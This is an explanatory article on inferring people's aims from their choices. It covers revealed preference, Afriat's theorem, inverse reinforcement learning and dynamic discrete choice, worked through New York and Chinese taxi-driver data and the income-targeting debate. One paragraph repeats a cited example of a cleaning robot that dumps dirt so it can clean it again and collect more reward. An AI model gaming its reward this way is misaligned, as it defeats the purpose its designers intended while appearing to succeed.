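# Inferring people's aims from their behaviour when they pursue several things at once: the case of taxi drivers

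## What does it mean to infer someone's aims from their choices?

Economists and machine-learning researchers both try to work out what people want by watching what they do. Economists have called this revealed preference since the 1930s. If a person picks one available option over another, they infer that the person prefers it. The machine-learning version, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), dates from around 2000 and uses a record of behaviour to estimate the quantity that the person seems to be trying to maximise. Both fields have to deal with people who care about several things at once. Taxi drivers have become a standard case because many choose their own hours and an electronic meter logs every paid trip.

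Suppose a New York taxi driver drops off a passenger after eight hours of work and goes home. The driver may be tired, or may have stopped because the day's takings reached a sum set that morning, which economists call income targeting. The last passenger may have wanted to go deep into Queens, where the wait for the next fare is long, or a colleague may be waiting at the garage for the car. All of these explanations fit that one decision, but they predict different responses to higher fares. Farber (2003), in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, found that hours worked so far were a good predictor of whether a driver would stop, while money earned so far was a weak one at best. This is evidence for tiredness and against income targeting, though it did not settle the debate.

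### Reward, policy and the inverse problem

Most of the vocabulary for comparing such explanations comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made one after another. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) starts from this model. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the driver, that means the place, the time, the hours worked and perhaps the takings so far. In each state the driver can choose between two actions, looking for another passenger or ending the shift. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. A driver who keeps looking in midtown may be ten blocks away in a quarter of an hour with another $10, or at Kennedy airport much later with a flat fare of $52.

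A reward is a number assigned to outcomes or actions that stands for how much the person wants them. Economists say utility, and the two words mean the same thing here. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a person picks an action in each state. "Go home after eight hours" is a policy, and so is "after dark, go home after one drop-off in ten, at random". The value of a policy is the total reward it can be expected to bring, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards lying further off:

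V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over all chance outcomes, and s and a are the state and action at each step. In the ordinary, forward problem, somebody supplies the reward and a computer searches for the policy with the highest value. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behaviour. Ng and Russell posed it in this form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the behaviour was optimal.

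That assumption, or some substitute for it, is necessary because we can infer nothing about what people want from their behaviour without a model of how their wants lead to choices. If the driver always takes the best action, a candidate reward is acceptable only when, in every state, the driver's choice has at least as high a long-run value as each alternative. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this condition as a set of linear inequalities and point out that, awkwardly, a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, since it makes any behaviour as good as any other.

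People do not always take the best action, so researchers commonly assume noisy rationality instead. Better options are then more likely, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · V(a))

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either of two options. If the options differ in value by 1, a person with β = 1 picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 95 per cent. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe this choice model as the most common of its kind in machine learning and in research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.

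AI researchers took up the inverse problem because rewards written by hand tend to go wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so it dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. They also cite Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example of a task where a designer can list what matters but may struggle to specify the trade-offs, while an expert can simply drive. A learned reward also has an advantage over a copied policy, because a small change in the surroundings can make the policy useless without changing what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse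 Reinforcement Learning* adds that the robot should not adopt the person's wants as its own. If it infers from someone's mornings that they want coffee, it should fetch the coffee rather than want coffee itself. More recently, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, estimated a reward for a language model from example answers alone, using eight features of each answer, such as its helpfulness and length.

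### When do choices fit any utility at all?

Economists began with a more basic question, whether a person's choices could have come from maximising some utility. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could afford a different one should not, on another day, buy the second when she could afford the first. Hendrik Houthakker extended this in 1950 to longer chains, so that choosing x over y, y over z and then z over x also counts as a contradiction. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem applies to a finite list of purchases and the prices at the time, which is the data an investigator actually has.

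Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give the modern statement. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over every bundle that cost no more, and a strict preference over every bundle that cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, GARP for short, forbids any chain of such preferences that returns to its starting point and has a strict link in it. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases obeys this axiom exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility accounts for all of them. (Concave means, roughly, that further helpings of the same thing add less and less.)

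A driver can break the axiom with two choices. In this example, the two goods are take-home pay and free time, and we assume the driver would like more of each. Under one contract, the garage charges no fee and the driver keeps $15 an hour. Under another, the driver pays the garage $120 for the shift and keeps $30 an hour.

| Contract | Pay for 6 hours | Pay for 10 hours | The driver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
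| No fee, $15 an hour | $90 | $150 | 10 hours |
| $120 fee, $30 an hour | $60 | $180 | 6 hours |

Under the contract without a fee, the driver chose ten hours for $150 over six hours for $90. The driver must therefore also prefer ten hours for $150 to six hours for $60, since $60 is less than $90 for the same work. Under the contract with the fee, the driver chose six hours for $60 over ten hours for $180, and so must prefer six hours for $60 to ten hours for $150, which pays even less than $180. These two preferences contradict each other, so no utility that rises with both money and free time can explain both choices.

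The surprising half of the theorem is the converse, that the absence of such cycles is enough. The proof gives each observation t two numbers, a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which can be read as the worth of an extra dollar on that occasion. With pₜ for the prices and xₜ for the chosen bundle, the numbers must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

for every pair of observations s and t. A computer can find such numbers, or establish that there are none, by linear programming. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ). The requirement that more be better cannot be dropped, because a utility that is the same for every bundle would fit any data whatever.

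Passing the test does not show that a driver's utility is simply money. A driver who wants $180 a day will work nine hours when an hour brings in $20 and six when it brings in $30. Every combination of income and hours available on the poor day was also available on the good day, but earning $180 in six hours was impossible on the poor day. The choices therefore reveal a preference for the good day's combination over the poor day's, but not the reverse, so there is no cycle and the driver passes. A driver who worked longer on the good day would also pass. The theorem guarantees that some utility fits each driver's choices but does not specify what it depends on, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many different utilities may be consistent with the same finite data.

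### Four ways of not maximising one quantity

When someone remarks that drivers "don't just maximise their earnings", the remark can mean at least four things, and they call for different methods.

In the mildest case, the utility has several ingredients. A driver may weigh fares against hours at the wheel, time spent idling and a liking for familiar streets. Arora and Doshi write such a reward as a weighted sum, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a measurable feature of the situation and each w is the weight the person puts on it. In one well-known application, researchers recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 such features. A taxi driver with such a reward still maximises a single number, the weighted sum, rather than fares alone.

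Another possibility is a utility that bends. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, writes down a simple version, with Y for the day's income and T for a reference point, a level of income at which the value of a further dollar changes abruptly:

U = (1 + α)(Y − T) − cost of hours worked, when Y is below T

U = (1 − α)(Y − T) − cost of hours worked, when Y is at or above T

With α = 0.2, each dollar is worth 1.2 units up to the reference point and 0.8 beyond it. This driver also maximises a single utility, and would also pass Afriat's test if the reference point stayed the same from day to day and each extra hour took at least as much effort as the last.

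The driver may instead have a clear aim and miss it. Some errors are random, and noisy rationality is a model of those. Afriat later proposed measuring how far imperfect choices fall short by how much one would have to shrink a person's budgets before the contradictions disappeared. For the driver in the table, with a twelve-hour day to divide and free time priced at the hourly rate, the budgets would have to shrink by just over an eighth. Other errors are systematic. A driver who overestimates the chance of an airport fare will wait too long outside hotels every night, and more data will not average that error out. An analyst who assumes only random noise will conclude that the driver likes waiting there. Tan and colleagues list loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains, among people's systematic departures from optimal choice, whereas Farber's formula includes it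 in the utility. The formula is the same whether the bend is something the driver wants or a mistake the driver makes.

The most radical reading is that there is no single utility to find. Tan and colleagues argue that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that people have no common scale on which to compare them. A driver may be unable to rank a lucrative Saturday night against a daughter's school play. This differs from indifference, because an extra $5 in fares would persuade an indifferent driver to work but might well not settle the matter for one who can't compare the two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a related objection, that data collectors usually force people to state a preference and offer no way to answer "I can't compare these". A perfectly rational person can then look error-prone. Taxi records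 are even worse, since every shift ends at some moment and the ending looks like a preference even if the driver had none.

### New York's taxis and their records

The way New York's taxi trade is organised makes it a good place to study such choices. A yellow taxi must carry a medallion, a licence that the city issues in limited numbers; Farber counted 13,238. Drivers who own neither car nor medallion typically lease a cab for a twelve-hour shift. They pay a fixed fee plus fuel, keep all the fares and tips, and can stop whenever they like within the twelve hours. In 2013 the city capped the fee for a standard car at between $115 for a day shift and $139 for a night shift late in the week, according to Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*. The fee is the same however long the driver works, so a driver who is already on the road has no reason to count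 it when deciding whether to work another hour, and keeps whatever that hour brings in, less fuel.

Drivers are not completely free to choose their hours. Two drivers commonly share a cab and switch at about five in the morning and five in the afternoon, so a day driver has a deadline. Farber points out that day drivers may therefore adjust their hours by starting earlier or later, before they know how the day will go, while night drivers can see how the evening goes and quit when business slows. Most drivers stop before their lease ends. In Farber's sample, day shifts averaged 9.5 hours and $248 in fares, and night shifts averaged 8.8 hours and $262.

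Until the late 2000s, researchers worked from small batches of handwritten trip sheets, some of which were hard to read. Since 2009, the companies that supply the meters have sent the city an electronic record of every yellow-taxi trip, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *TLC Trip Records User Guide* (2019). Farber obtained five years of these records, covering about 180 million trips a year, with encrypted licence numbers that allowed him to follow each driver from trip to trip. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Data Dictionary* (2025) shows that the public version includes times, zones, distances and charges for each trip, but no driver identifier.

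Even the full records omit several things a driver might care about. Cash tips are missing. Passengers paid about 46 per cent of fares in cash in 2013, and tips on card payments averaged around 20 per cent, so a sizeable part of many drivers' income goes unrecorded. Farber leaves tips out altogether, which is harmless unless the rate of tipping varies with hourly fare income. The meter also runs only while a passenger is aboard, so the records don't show where the cab went between trips, or whether the driver was looking for a fare or taking a break. Researchers use rules of thumb to tell the two apart. Thakral and Tô count a gap between two Manhattan trips as a break if it lasts at least 30 minutes, with longer thresholds elsewhere. On that definition, drivers spend 30 per cent of a typical shift searching and 16 per cent on break. Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*,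 also try a cut-off of ten minutes.

Researchers have to infer when a driver decided to stop, because the meter doesn't record the end of a shift. Farber assumes that a shift has ended when more than six hours pass before the driver's next trip, and Buchholz and colleagues use five. The records also don't show which drivers had to hand the car over, so Buchholz and colleagues guess from how many different people drive the same cab and how often it changes hands in the late afternoon.

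The data don't show what a driver gave up by going home. In Afriat's setting, the investigator knows the prices, and so knows every bundle of goods the shopper could have bought instead. When a driver quits after eight hours, it is uncertain whether there would have been another passenger, how far away that passenger would have been, and where they would have wanted to go. To infer a preference from the driver's choice, an investigator must first estimate what continuing would have been worth, using the trips of drivers who kept working.

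## How are the weights a driver puts on money, time and idleness estimated?

Once an analyst knows roughly how much money another trip would have earned a driver and how many minutes it would have taken, the next step is to estimate how the driver weighs money against time. Analysts usually write the driver's reward as a weighted sum of money, time and idleness, assume a rule for how rewards lead to choices, and search for the weights that make the recorded choices most likely. Economists and machine-learning researchers developed nearly the same procedure independently. In both versions, the estimated weights depend on how consistent the analyst assumes the driver to be.

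### Weights are exchange rates

A simple reward for a taxi driver could be

R = w₁ · fares + w₂ · hours + w₃ · empty minutes + w₄ · familiarity

where w₁ and w₄ are probably positive and the other two negative. Hours cover all the time at work, with or without a passenger. Familiarity needs a measure, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *cGAIL*, a study of drivers in Shenzhen, count how often the driver has visited the area before. The weight on empty minutes is easy to misread. An empty cab earns nothing, but that loss already shows up in the fares, and the time already shows up in the hours. So w₃ covers only what the driver dislikes about idling as such, perhaps the boredom.

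Here are some invented weights, with familiarity simplified to whether a trip ends in an area the driver knows well.

| Feature | Weight | Weight divided by the weight on a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A dollar of fares | 0.5 | $1 |
| An hour of work | −20 | −$40 |
| An empty minute | −0.1 | −$0.20 |
| A trip ending in a familiar area | 0.5 | $1 |

This driver treats an hour with a passenger as equivalent to losing $40, and an hour without one as equivalent to losing $52. If all the weights in the middle column were ten times larger, the driver would still rank every possible shift in the same order, so only their ratios are meaningful. (Some less obvious changes to a reward also leave behaviour unchanged.) An analyst can therefore find that one driver will give up an hour for $40 and another for $25, but can't conclude that either wants money more intensely.

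Shou, Di and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Passenger-Seeking Policies on E-hailing Platforms*, fixed the weight on fares at 1, so that the other weight is measured in money. They studied 44,160 drivers for the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi over three weekday mornings in Beijing. They estimated the cost of driving at 0.64 yuan per unit of distance, the value at which the best policy matched the drivers' most common action in as many situations as possible. They describe this as fuel and other running costs, but it would also include any dislike of driving around. Their model puts no weight on time, because it covers a fixed three hours and drivers cannot stop early.

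### From weights to probabilities

In economics, the noise in noisy rationality usually stands for things the driver knows and the records omit, such as a sore back or a phone call from home. Let V be the part of an option's value that the analyst can calculate. On each occasion the driver adds a private amount to the value of each option and takes the option with the larger total. If these private amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale σ, the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve, and

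P(continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_continue − V_stop)/σ))

This is the earlier choice rule with β = 1/σ. If we measure value in dollars, σ is in dollars too, and a larger σ means a less consistent driver. The formula also runs backwards, from the frequency of a choice to its value:

V_continue − V_stop = σ · ln( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose the next trip is expected to bring $12 and take 20 minutes, and the driver carries on after 34 per cent of such drop-offs. If we ignore later trips for now and set the value of going home at zero, continuing is worth 12 − c/3, where c is the cost to the driver of an hour's work. The odds of continuing are 0.34/0.66, whose natural logarithm is −0.66. If the noise scale σ is $2, continuing must be worth −$1.33, so c/3 is $13.33 and an hour costs the driver $40. If σ is $4, continuing must be worth −$2.65 and an hour costs $44. The driver's behaviour is the same in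 both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's assumption about noise.

One solution is to observe the same driver at different fares. If the expected fare rises to $15 for the same 20 minutes, the driver with σ = $2 should continue 70 per cent of the time and the driver with σ = $4 only 52 per cent. With enough variation in fares, the analyst can estimate σ and c together. But the variation has to come from something other than the driver's own state. If fares are higher late in the shift, when the driver is also more tired, the comparison no longer works.

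The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. With a normal bell curve of the same spread as the logistic curve for σ = $2, the example gives $40.50 instead of $40. But if the driver had continued only once in a thousand times, the two curves would give prices almost $8 apart. Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2016), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, cite Magnac and Thesmar's result that if the analyst leaves the form of the utility open, choices determine it only once the analyst has fully specified the distribution of the noise. Buchholz, Shum and Xu instead assume that utility is a weighted sum, leave the noise distribution open, and estimate the weights up to a common scale. On New York taxi records, with about 24 trips to a shift, they could trace the noise distribution only between roughly its 5th and 25th percentiles, because the drivers' chances of quitting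 after any one trip rarely fell outside that range.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

A route or a shift contains dozens of choices, and each affects the ones that come after it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) handles this by assigning probabilities to whole paths. It starts from Abbeel and Ng's result that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, any policy that matches the driver's expected feature totals also matches the driver's expected reward, whatever the weights are. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), by the same researchers, gives an example. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, a model of that driver should match those totals, on average, for the same trips.

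That isn't enough to pin the model down. It could avoid interstates on every trip but one, and on that one drive in circles for 136 miles. Ziebart and colleagues therefore chose, among all the distributions over paths with the right totals, the one with the highest entropy. This is the distribution that spreads probability as evenly as the totals allow, and so builds in no further preferences. Write ζ for a path, f(ζ) for its list of feature totals and f̃ for the average totals in the records. The problem is then to

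maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

Attach a multiplier w to each of the feature constraints and λ to the last one, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero. This gives −ln P(ζ) − 1 + w · f(ζ) + λ = 0, or

P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(ζ)) over all paths. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights, and the formula is noisy rationality applied to whole paths, with σ = 1. So one can get to the same rule from a story about private reasons or from a wish to assume as little as possible.

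To fit the weights, take the average log-probability of the recorded paths, which is w · f̃ − ln Z(w). The derivative of ln Z(w) is the model's own average feature totals, so

gradient = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = observed totals − expected totals

In 100 drop-offs like those in the earlier example, the driver continued after 34, earning $408 in 680 minutes. If the current weights give continuing a 50 per cent chance, the expected totals are $600 and 1,000 minutes. Both are too high, so both weights are lowered, which makes a dollar count for less and a minute count more heavily against continuing. But many pairs of weights give a 34 per cent chance of continuing. Two examples are 0.5 per dollar with −20 per hour, and 0.25 with −11, which value an hour at $40 and $44, as before. Since every trip here brings $12 for 20 minutes, the two totals always move together and the gradient can't separate the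 weights. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that matching feature totals is enough to imitate someone but not to identify their weights.

For a map or a shift with many states, nobody could list all the paths. The algorithm avoids this by working through the states in both directions:

1. Add up the features in the recorded behaviour, and start with any weights.
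2. Work backwards from the end of the trip or shift, where Z = 1. For each action, multiply the exponential of its reward by the Z of the state it leads to. The Z of a state is the sum over its actions.
3. Divide each action's Z by the Z of its state. This gives the probability of taking that action there.
4. Place the driver in the starting state and use these probabilities to work forwards, which gives the expected number of visits to each state.
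5. Multiply visits by features to get the expected totals.
6. Raise the weight of any feature whose observed total exceeds the expected one, lower it in the opposite case, and go back to step 2 until the totals agree.

When each action has only one possible outcome, as a turn at a junction does, the log-probability has a single peak, so the starting weights don't affect the result. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes most IRL algorithms as repeating two coupled steps.

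### The economists' version

Economists had been fitting almost the same model since 1987, when John Rust studied how the maintenance manager of a bus company, Harold Zurcher, decided when to replace engines. Replacing an engine early wastes money, and waiting too long risks a breakdown. A driver's choice between going home and looking for another passenger has the same structure, and economists use the term dynamic discrete choice for models of this kind. With u for the immediate reward and s′ for the next state, Rust's equations are

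v(s, a) = u(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(v(s, a)/σ)

P(a in s) = exp((v(s, a) − V(s))/σ)

The sum in the second line runs over the available actions. V(s) is the value the driver can expect on arriving in state s, before learning the private reasons that apply on that occasion. When σ and γ are 1 and each action has only one possible outcome, the logarithm of Z in step 2 of the algorithm obeys the same equation as V, so the two methods give every choice the same probability and produce the same weights.

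This lets the analyst put later trips back into the example. Suppose that after each trip the driver faces the same choice again, with the same 34 per cent chance of continuing, and ignore discounting. The chance to choose again is worth −σ ln(0.66), or $0.83 when σ is $2. Continuing now brings $12 plus that $0.83, so the estimated cost of an hour to the driver rises from $40 to about $42.50. When σ is $4, it rises from $44 to $49. Including later trips makes the noise assumption matter more, because the analyst now also assumes that the driver expects to have private reasons in future.

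That assumption makes sense if the noise consists of real reasons. If it consists of mistakes, the driver may plan as though there will be none. The analyst calculates that going home is best after the next trip, so for such a driver the option of a further trip adds nothing and the price stays at $40. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the same difference with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same street. A driver who plans for no future noise takes each first street half the time, so the three routes get 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Under maximum entropy each gets a third. Ziebart and colleagues count this in favour of maximum entropy, and it does seem odd for equally good routes to have different probabilities. But maximum entropy also gives odd results. It counts a road that splits around a traffic island as two routes, and so predicts that more drivers will take it.

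The 2008 method is less suitable when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a cab stand might offer a one-in-ten chance of a fare worth 10 units, in units where σ is 1, and nothing otherwise. Rust's driver values this at its average, 1. The 2008 formula averages the exponentials of the outcomes and then takes the logarithm, which gives 7.7, as if the driver could partly choose whether a fare appears. Ziebart and colleagues introduced the formula as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. That is reasonable for choosing roads but not for finding passengers. In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey replaced it with maximum causal entropy, which uses the ordinary average and matches Rust's model exactly.

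### What the method found about cab drivers

In the first large test, which concerned routes, Ziebart and colleagues gave GPS loggers to 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The researchers described each route by 22 totals, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and used a fifth of the usable trips to fit one set of weights for all 25 drivers. On the other 7,403 trips, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent when they simply predicted the fastest route. They reported the weights as exchange rates in seconds of driving. For instance, each road segment added a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds, which counts against routes made up of many short streets.

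*Navigate Like a Cabbie* fitted the weights to 80 per cent of the routes and added the time of day and live traffic reports. The overlap rose to 82.6 per cent, though it's unclear how much of the gain came from the extra features and how much from the extra data. Given the destination, the model predicted 93.2 per cent of turns correctly, compared with 86.2 per cent for the best model that relied on how often drivers had made each turn before. These results support the idea that drivers trade off several things when they choose a road. The features didn't include money or rest, so the results don't show how drivers weigh them.

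Such weights may change over time. In *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2019) used GPS records from Shenzhen to study what drivers learn as their earnings improve. They divided the city into 1,158 cells and the day into five-minute slots, and treated the search for passengers as a series of moves between neighbouring cells. Of the ten features in their reward, four described the driver's own circumstances, such as distance from home and time since the start of the shift. The other six included the usual number of pickups in a cell, the average trip length and the traffic. With about 330,000 states, they could not estimate every transition probability, so they used a method related to maximum-entropy IRL that works from a sample of paths.

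Pan and colleagues started from the 3,000 highest earners in each month and picked the 200 whose hourly earnings rose most between July and December 2016, along with 200 whose earnings barely changed. After more than three months, the improving drivers' weights on pickups, trip time and traffic had shifted significantly, but their weights on personal circumstances had not. None of the steady group's weights had changed significantly. One improving driver, whom the researchers call John, went from 41.84 to 52.24 yuan an hour while putting more weight on busy areas and on being near the train station. With fifty tests per group at the 5 per cent level, chance alone would normally produce two or three false positives in each group. The steady group had none, which suggests that the improving drivers' shifts were not just chance.

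I hesitate, though, to call this a change in what the drivers want. Their fares are not among the ten features, so the weight on pickups partly reflects a wish to earn. John may have wanted money just as much in July but known less about where to find it. The method also assumes that each driver's policy is close to the best available, which is why Pan and colleagues chose top earners. But if a driver's hourly income then rises by a quarter, the earlier policy was presumably not close to the best.

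Differences between places raise the same doubt. Zhang and colleagues fitted maximum-entropy weights to one Shenzhen driver twice, once for the east of the city and once for the west. In the east the driver seemed to like fast roads and avoid popular areas, and in the west the reverse. About 90 per cent of drivers showed a significant difference of this kind. They suggest that the driver in their example was avoiding congestion downtown, while in the more rural west slow traffic was a sign of passengers. If so, the driver wanted passengers in both places, but the features meant different things. They therefore let the reward depend on the driver and the location, and fitted it to all drivers together with a neural network. This made the learned preferences and policies 36.2 per cent more accurate on average than those from competing methods, but the weights no longer form a short list of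 exchange rates.

Most of these studies learn from competent drivers. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, argue that this leaves part of the reward unknown. If an expert always takes the best of three roads, the expert's behaviour can't show whether the second-best road is slightly worse or disastrous. They used GPS records from 5,000 taxis in Hangzhou to rank drivers by the share of the day they spent empty. They then took ten drivers from each of three ranks and looked for weights that would separate the ranks as widely as possible. They had to estimate 4,406 weights, one for each direction of each road segment. The resulting weights gave the airport a high value, even though the best drivers didn't go there especially often, and gave downtown a rather low one.

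Castro and colleagues estimated 4,406 weights from only thirty drivers and did not test the result on other drivers. More importantly, the ranking assumes that every driver is trying to stay busy, so it treats one with a lot of empty time as failing, when that driver may prefer a quiet day. The method identifies what makes a driver good by the researchers' measure, which is useful for advising new drivers but is not the same as what each driver wants.

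Later researchers have moved beyond the hand-picked features of the Pittsburgh study. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, cites a 2023 neural-network method by Zhao and Liang in which the reward for a road depends on the context. The older approach is still used where data are scarce. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits constant maximum-entropy weights to 900 recorded moments from ten pairs of drivers, each time testing them on a pair left out of the fitting. A quarter of those moments come from vehicles that were almost stationary, because without them the fit can't estimate a weight for standing still. Similarly, taxi records that cover only paid trips can't be used to estimate the weight a driver puts on idleness.

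### Where a weighted sum fails

Some sensible choices don't fit any set of weights. Suppose a driver can work one of three shifts and cares only about fares and hours.

| Shift | Fares | Hours | Net worth at $10 an hour | Net worth at $20 an hour | Net worth at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | 11 | $190 | $80 | −$30 |
| B | $200 | 6 | $140 | $80 | $20 |
| C | $240 | 8.8 | $152 | $64 | −$24 |

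Shift A beats C if the driver values an hour at less than about $27, and B beats C if the driver values it at more than about $14. So at least one of them is better than C whatever value the driver puts on an hour. This is because a driver who alternated between A and B would average $250 for 8.5 hours, which is more money for less work than C. Noise does little to explain a preference for C, since a noisy driver would sometimes pick C but never pick it most often. Yet a driver with the rule "reach $230, then minimise hours" picks C every time, because B falls short of the target and A takes longer than necessary.

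An analyst who fitted a price of time to this driver would still get an estimate, along with a large estimate of noise. The driver would therefore look erratic despite following a simple rule exactly.

A utility function that bends at a reference income can account for the choice of C. In Farber's formula, with the reference point at $230, α = 0.5 and a penalty of 15 units per hour, C scores higher than both A and B. With α = 0.2, no hourly penalty puts C ahead of both, so the bend has to be fairly sharp. Another solution is to add a feature for reaching $230. With a bonus of 100 for reaching it and a penalty of 1 per hour, C scores 91.2, A scores 89 and B scores −6. Both solutions still rank shifts by a single number, but they drop the assumption that each dollar counts the same, and they require the model to keep track of the day's takings.

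*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some goals cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a garage lets a driver work from either the airport or the station, but wants him to use the same one on Monday and Tuesday. If both acceptable plans earn the highest possible reward, then each stand must be a best choice on each day, so switching earns just as much. The reward can rule out switching only if Tuesday's state includes where the driver was on Monday.

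Some preferences can't be represented by a sum of rewards, even with extra memory. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the conditions under which maximising an expected sum of rewards can represent someone's preferences. One of them is continuity, which roughly means that a small enough change in the odds of one outcome can't outweigh everything else. A driver who wants the best possible chance of reaching $230, and considers hours only to break ties, violates this condition. A driver with the bonus of 100 would accept a chance of reaching the target that was one percentage point lower in return for just over an hour off. The strict driver would refuse any such trade, however small the drop in the chance, so no finite bonus can represent that driver's preferences.

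Targets for averages cause a different problem. A driver who wants to average at least $230 a shift in as few hours as possible should work A on three days in ten and B on the other seven, which averages exactly $230 and 7.5 hours. If an hour is valued at $20, this mixture is worth the same as A every day or B every day. But the driver prefers the mixture, because A every day means needless work and B every day misses the target. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several expected totals only if the ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of those totals. A driver who always picks C must care about each day separately, since someone with a monthly budget could reach the same average income in less time by mixing A and B.

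Some methods infer more than one objective. Babeş, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, sort recorded behaviour into groups and estimate a separate reward for each, which could distinguish a driver's ordinary weekdays from the days before the rent is due. This would not explain the choice of C, because each group's reward is still a weighted sum. Scobee and Sastry (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward and search for the prohibitions that best explain why people don't act in ways that would increase it. For the driver who picks C, the known reward could be a preference for short shifts, and the missing prohibition would be "don't go home with less than $230". The search can find that rule only if the state includes the day's takings and the analyst has listed such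 a limit as a candidate.

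## Do taxi drivers stop work once they have earned enough?

A driver who works until the takings reach $230 and then goes home doesn't fit any fixed set of weights on money and time. Economists have argued since 1997 about whether real drivers behave like this. Much of the argument is about the labour supply elasticity, the percentage change in hours worked when the wage rises by 1 per cent. For taxi drivers, the wage means fares per hour of work, including time spent looking for passengers.

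In the standard economic model, a driver works longer on days when an hour brings in more, so the elasticity of hours with respect to the wage is positive. Unlike one good day, a permanent rise in fares makes the driver noticeably richer, and the driver may use some of the gain to work less. Farber cites an estimate by Ashenfelter, Doran and Schaller that the elasticity was −0.2 after New York's fare increases of 1996 and 2004. A negative response to a permanent rise is therefore not evidence of income targeting, and the dispute is about temporary changes in pay. For a driver with a strict daily target, the elasticity for temporary changes is −1, because hours must fall in proportion as the wage rises to keep income the same.

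Working to a daily target reduces a driver's earnings. The driver in the earlier example, who wants $180 a day, works nine hours on a day that pays $20 an hour and six hours on a day that pays $30 an hour, making $360 in total. Splitting the same fifteen hours evenly between the two days would bring in $375, and moving more of them to the better-paid day would bring in more still.

### The first estimates

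Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler (1997) started the dispute with three batches of New York trip sheets. One covered 70 shifts by 13 drivers in the spring of 1994, another covered 1,044 shifts over eight days in 1990, and the third covered 712 shifts over three days in 1988. Camerer and his colleagues compared the length of each shift with its average hourly earnings, adjusting for things like the weather and whether it was a day or night shift. The elasticities of shift length with respect to hourly earnings were between −0.62 and −0.19.

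Camerer and his co-authors recognised a flaw in this comparison. The wage on a shift is income divided by hours, so any error in the recorded hours produces an opposite error in the wage. If a driver works eight hours for $240 but the sheet shows ten, the shift looks longer and worse paid, at $24 an hour instead of $30. Enough errors like this would produce a negative elasticity even if the wage had no effect on drivers' hours. They therefore replaced each driver's own wage with a prediction based on what other drivers had earned per hour on the same date. In the two larger batches, the elasticities became more negative, between −1.31 and −0.93, which is about what a strict target implies. In the smallest batch, they were close to zero.

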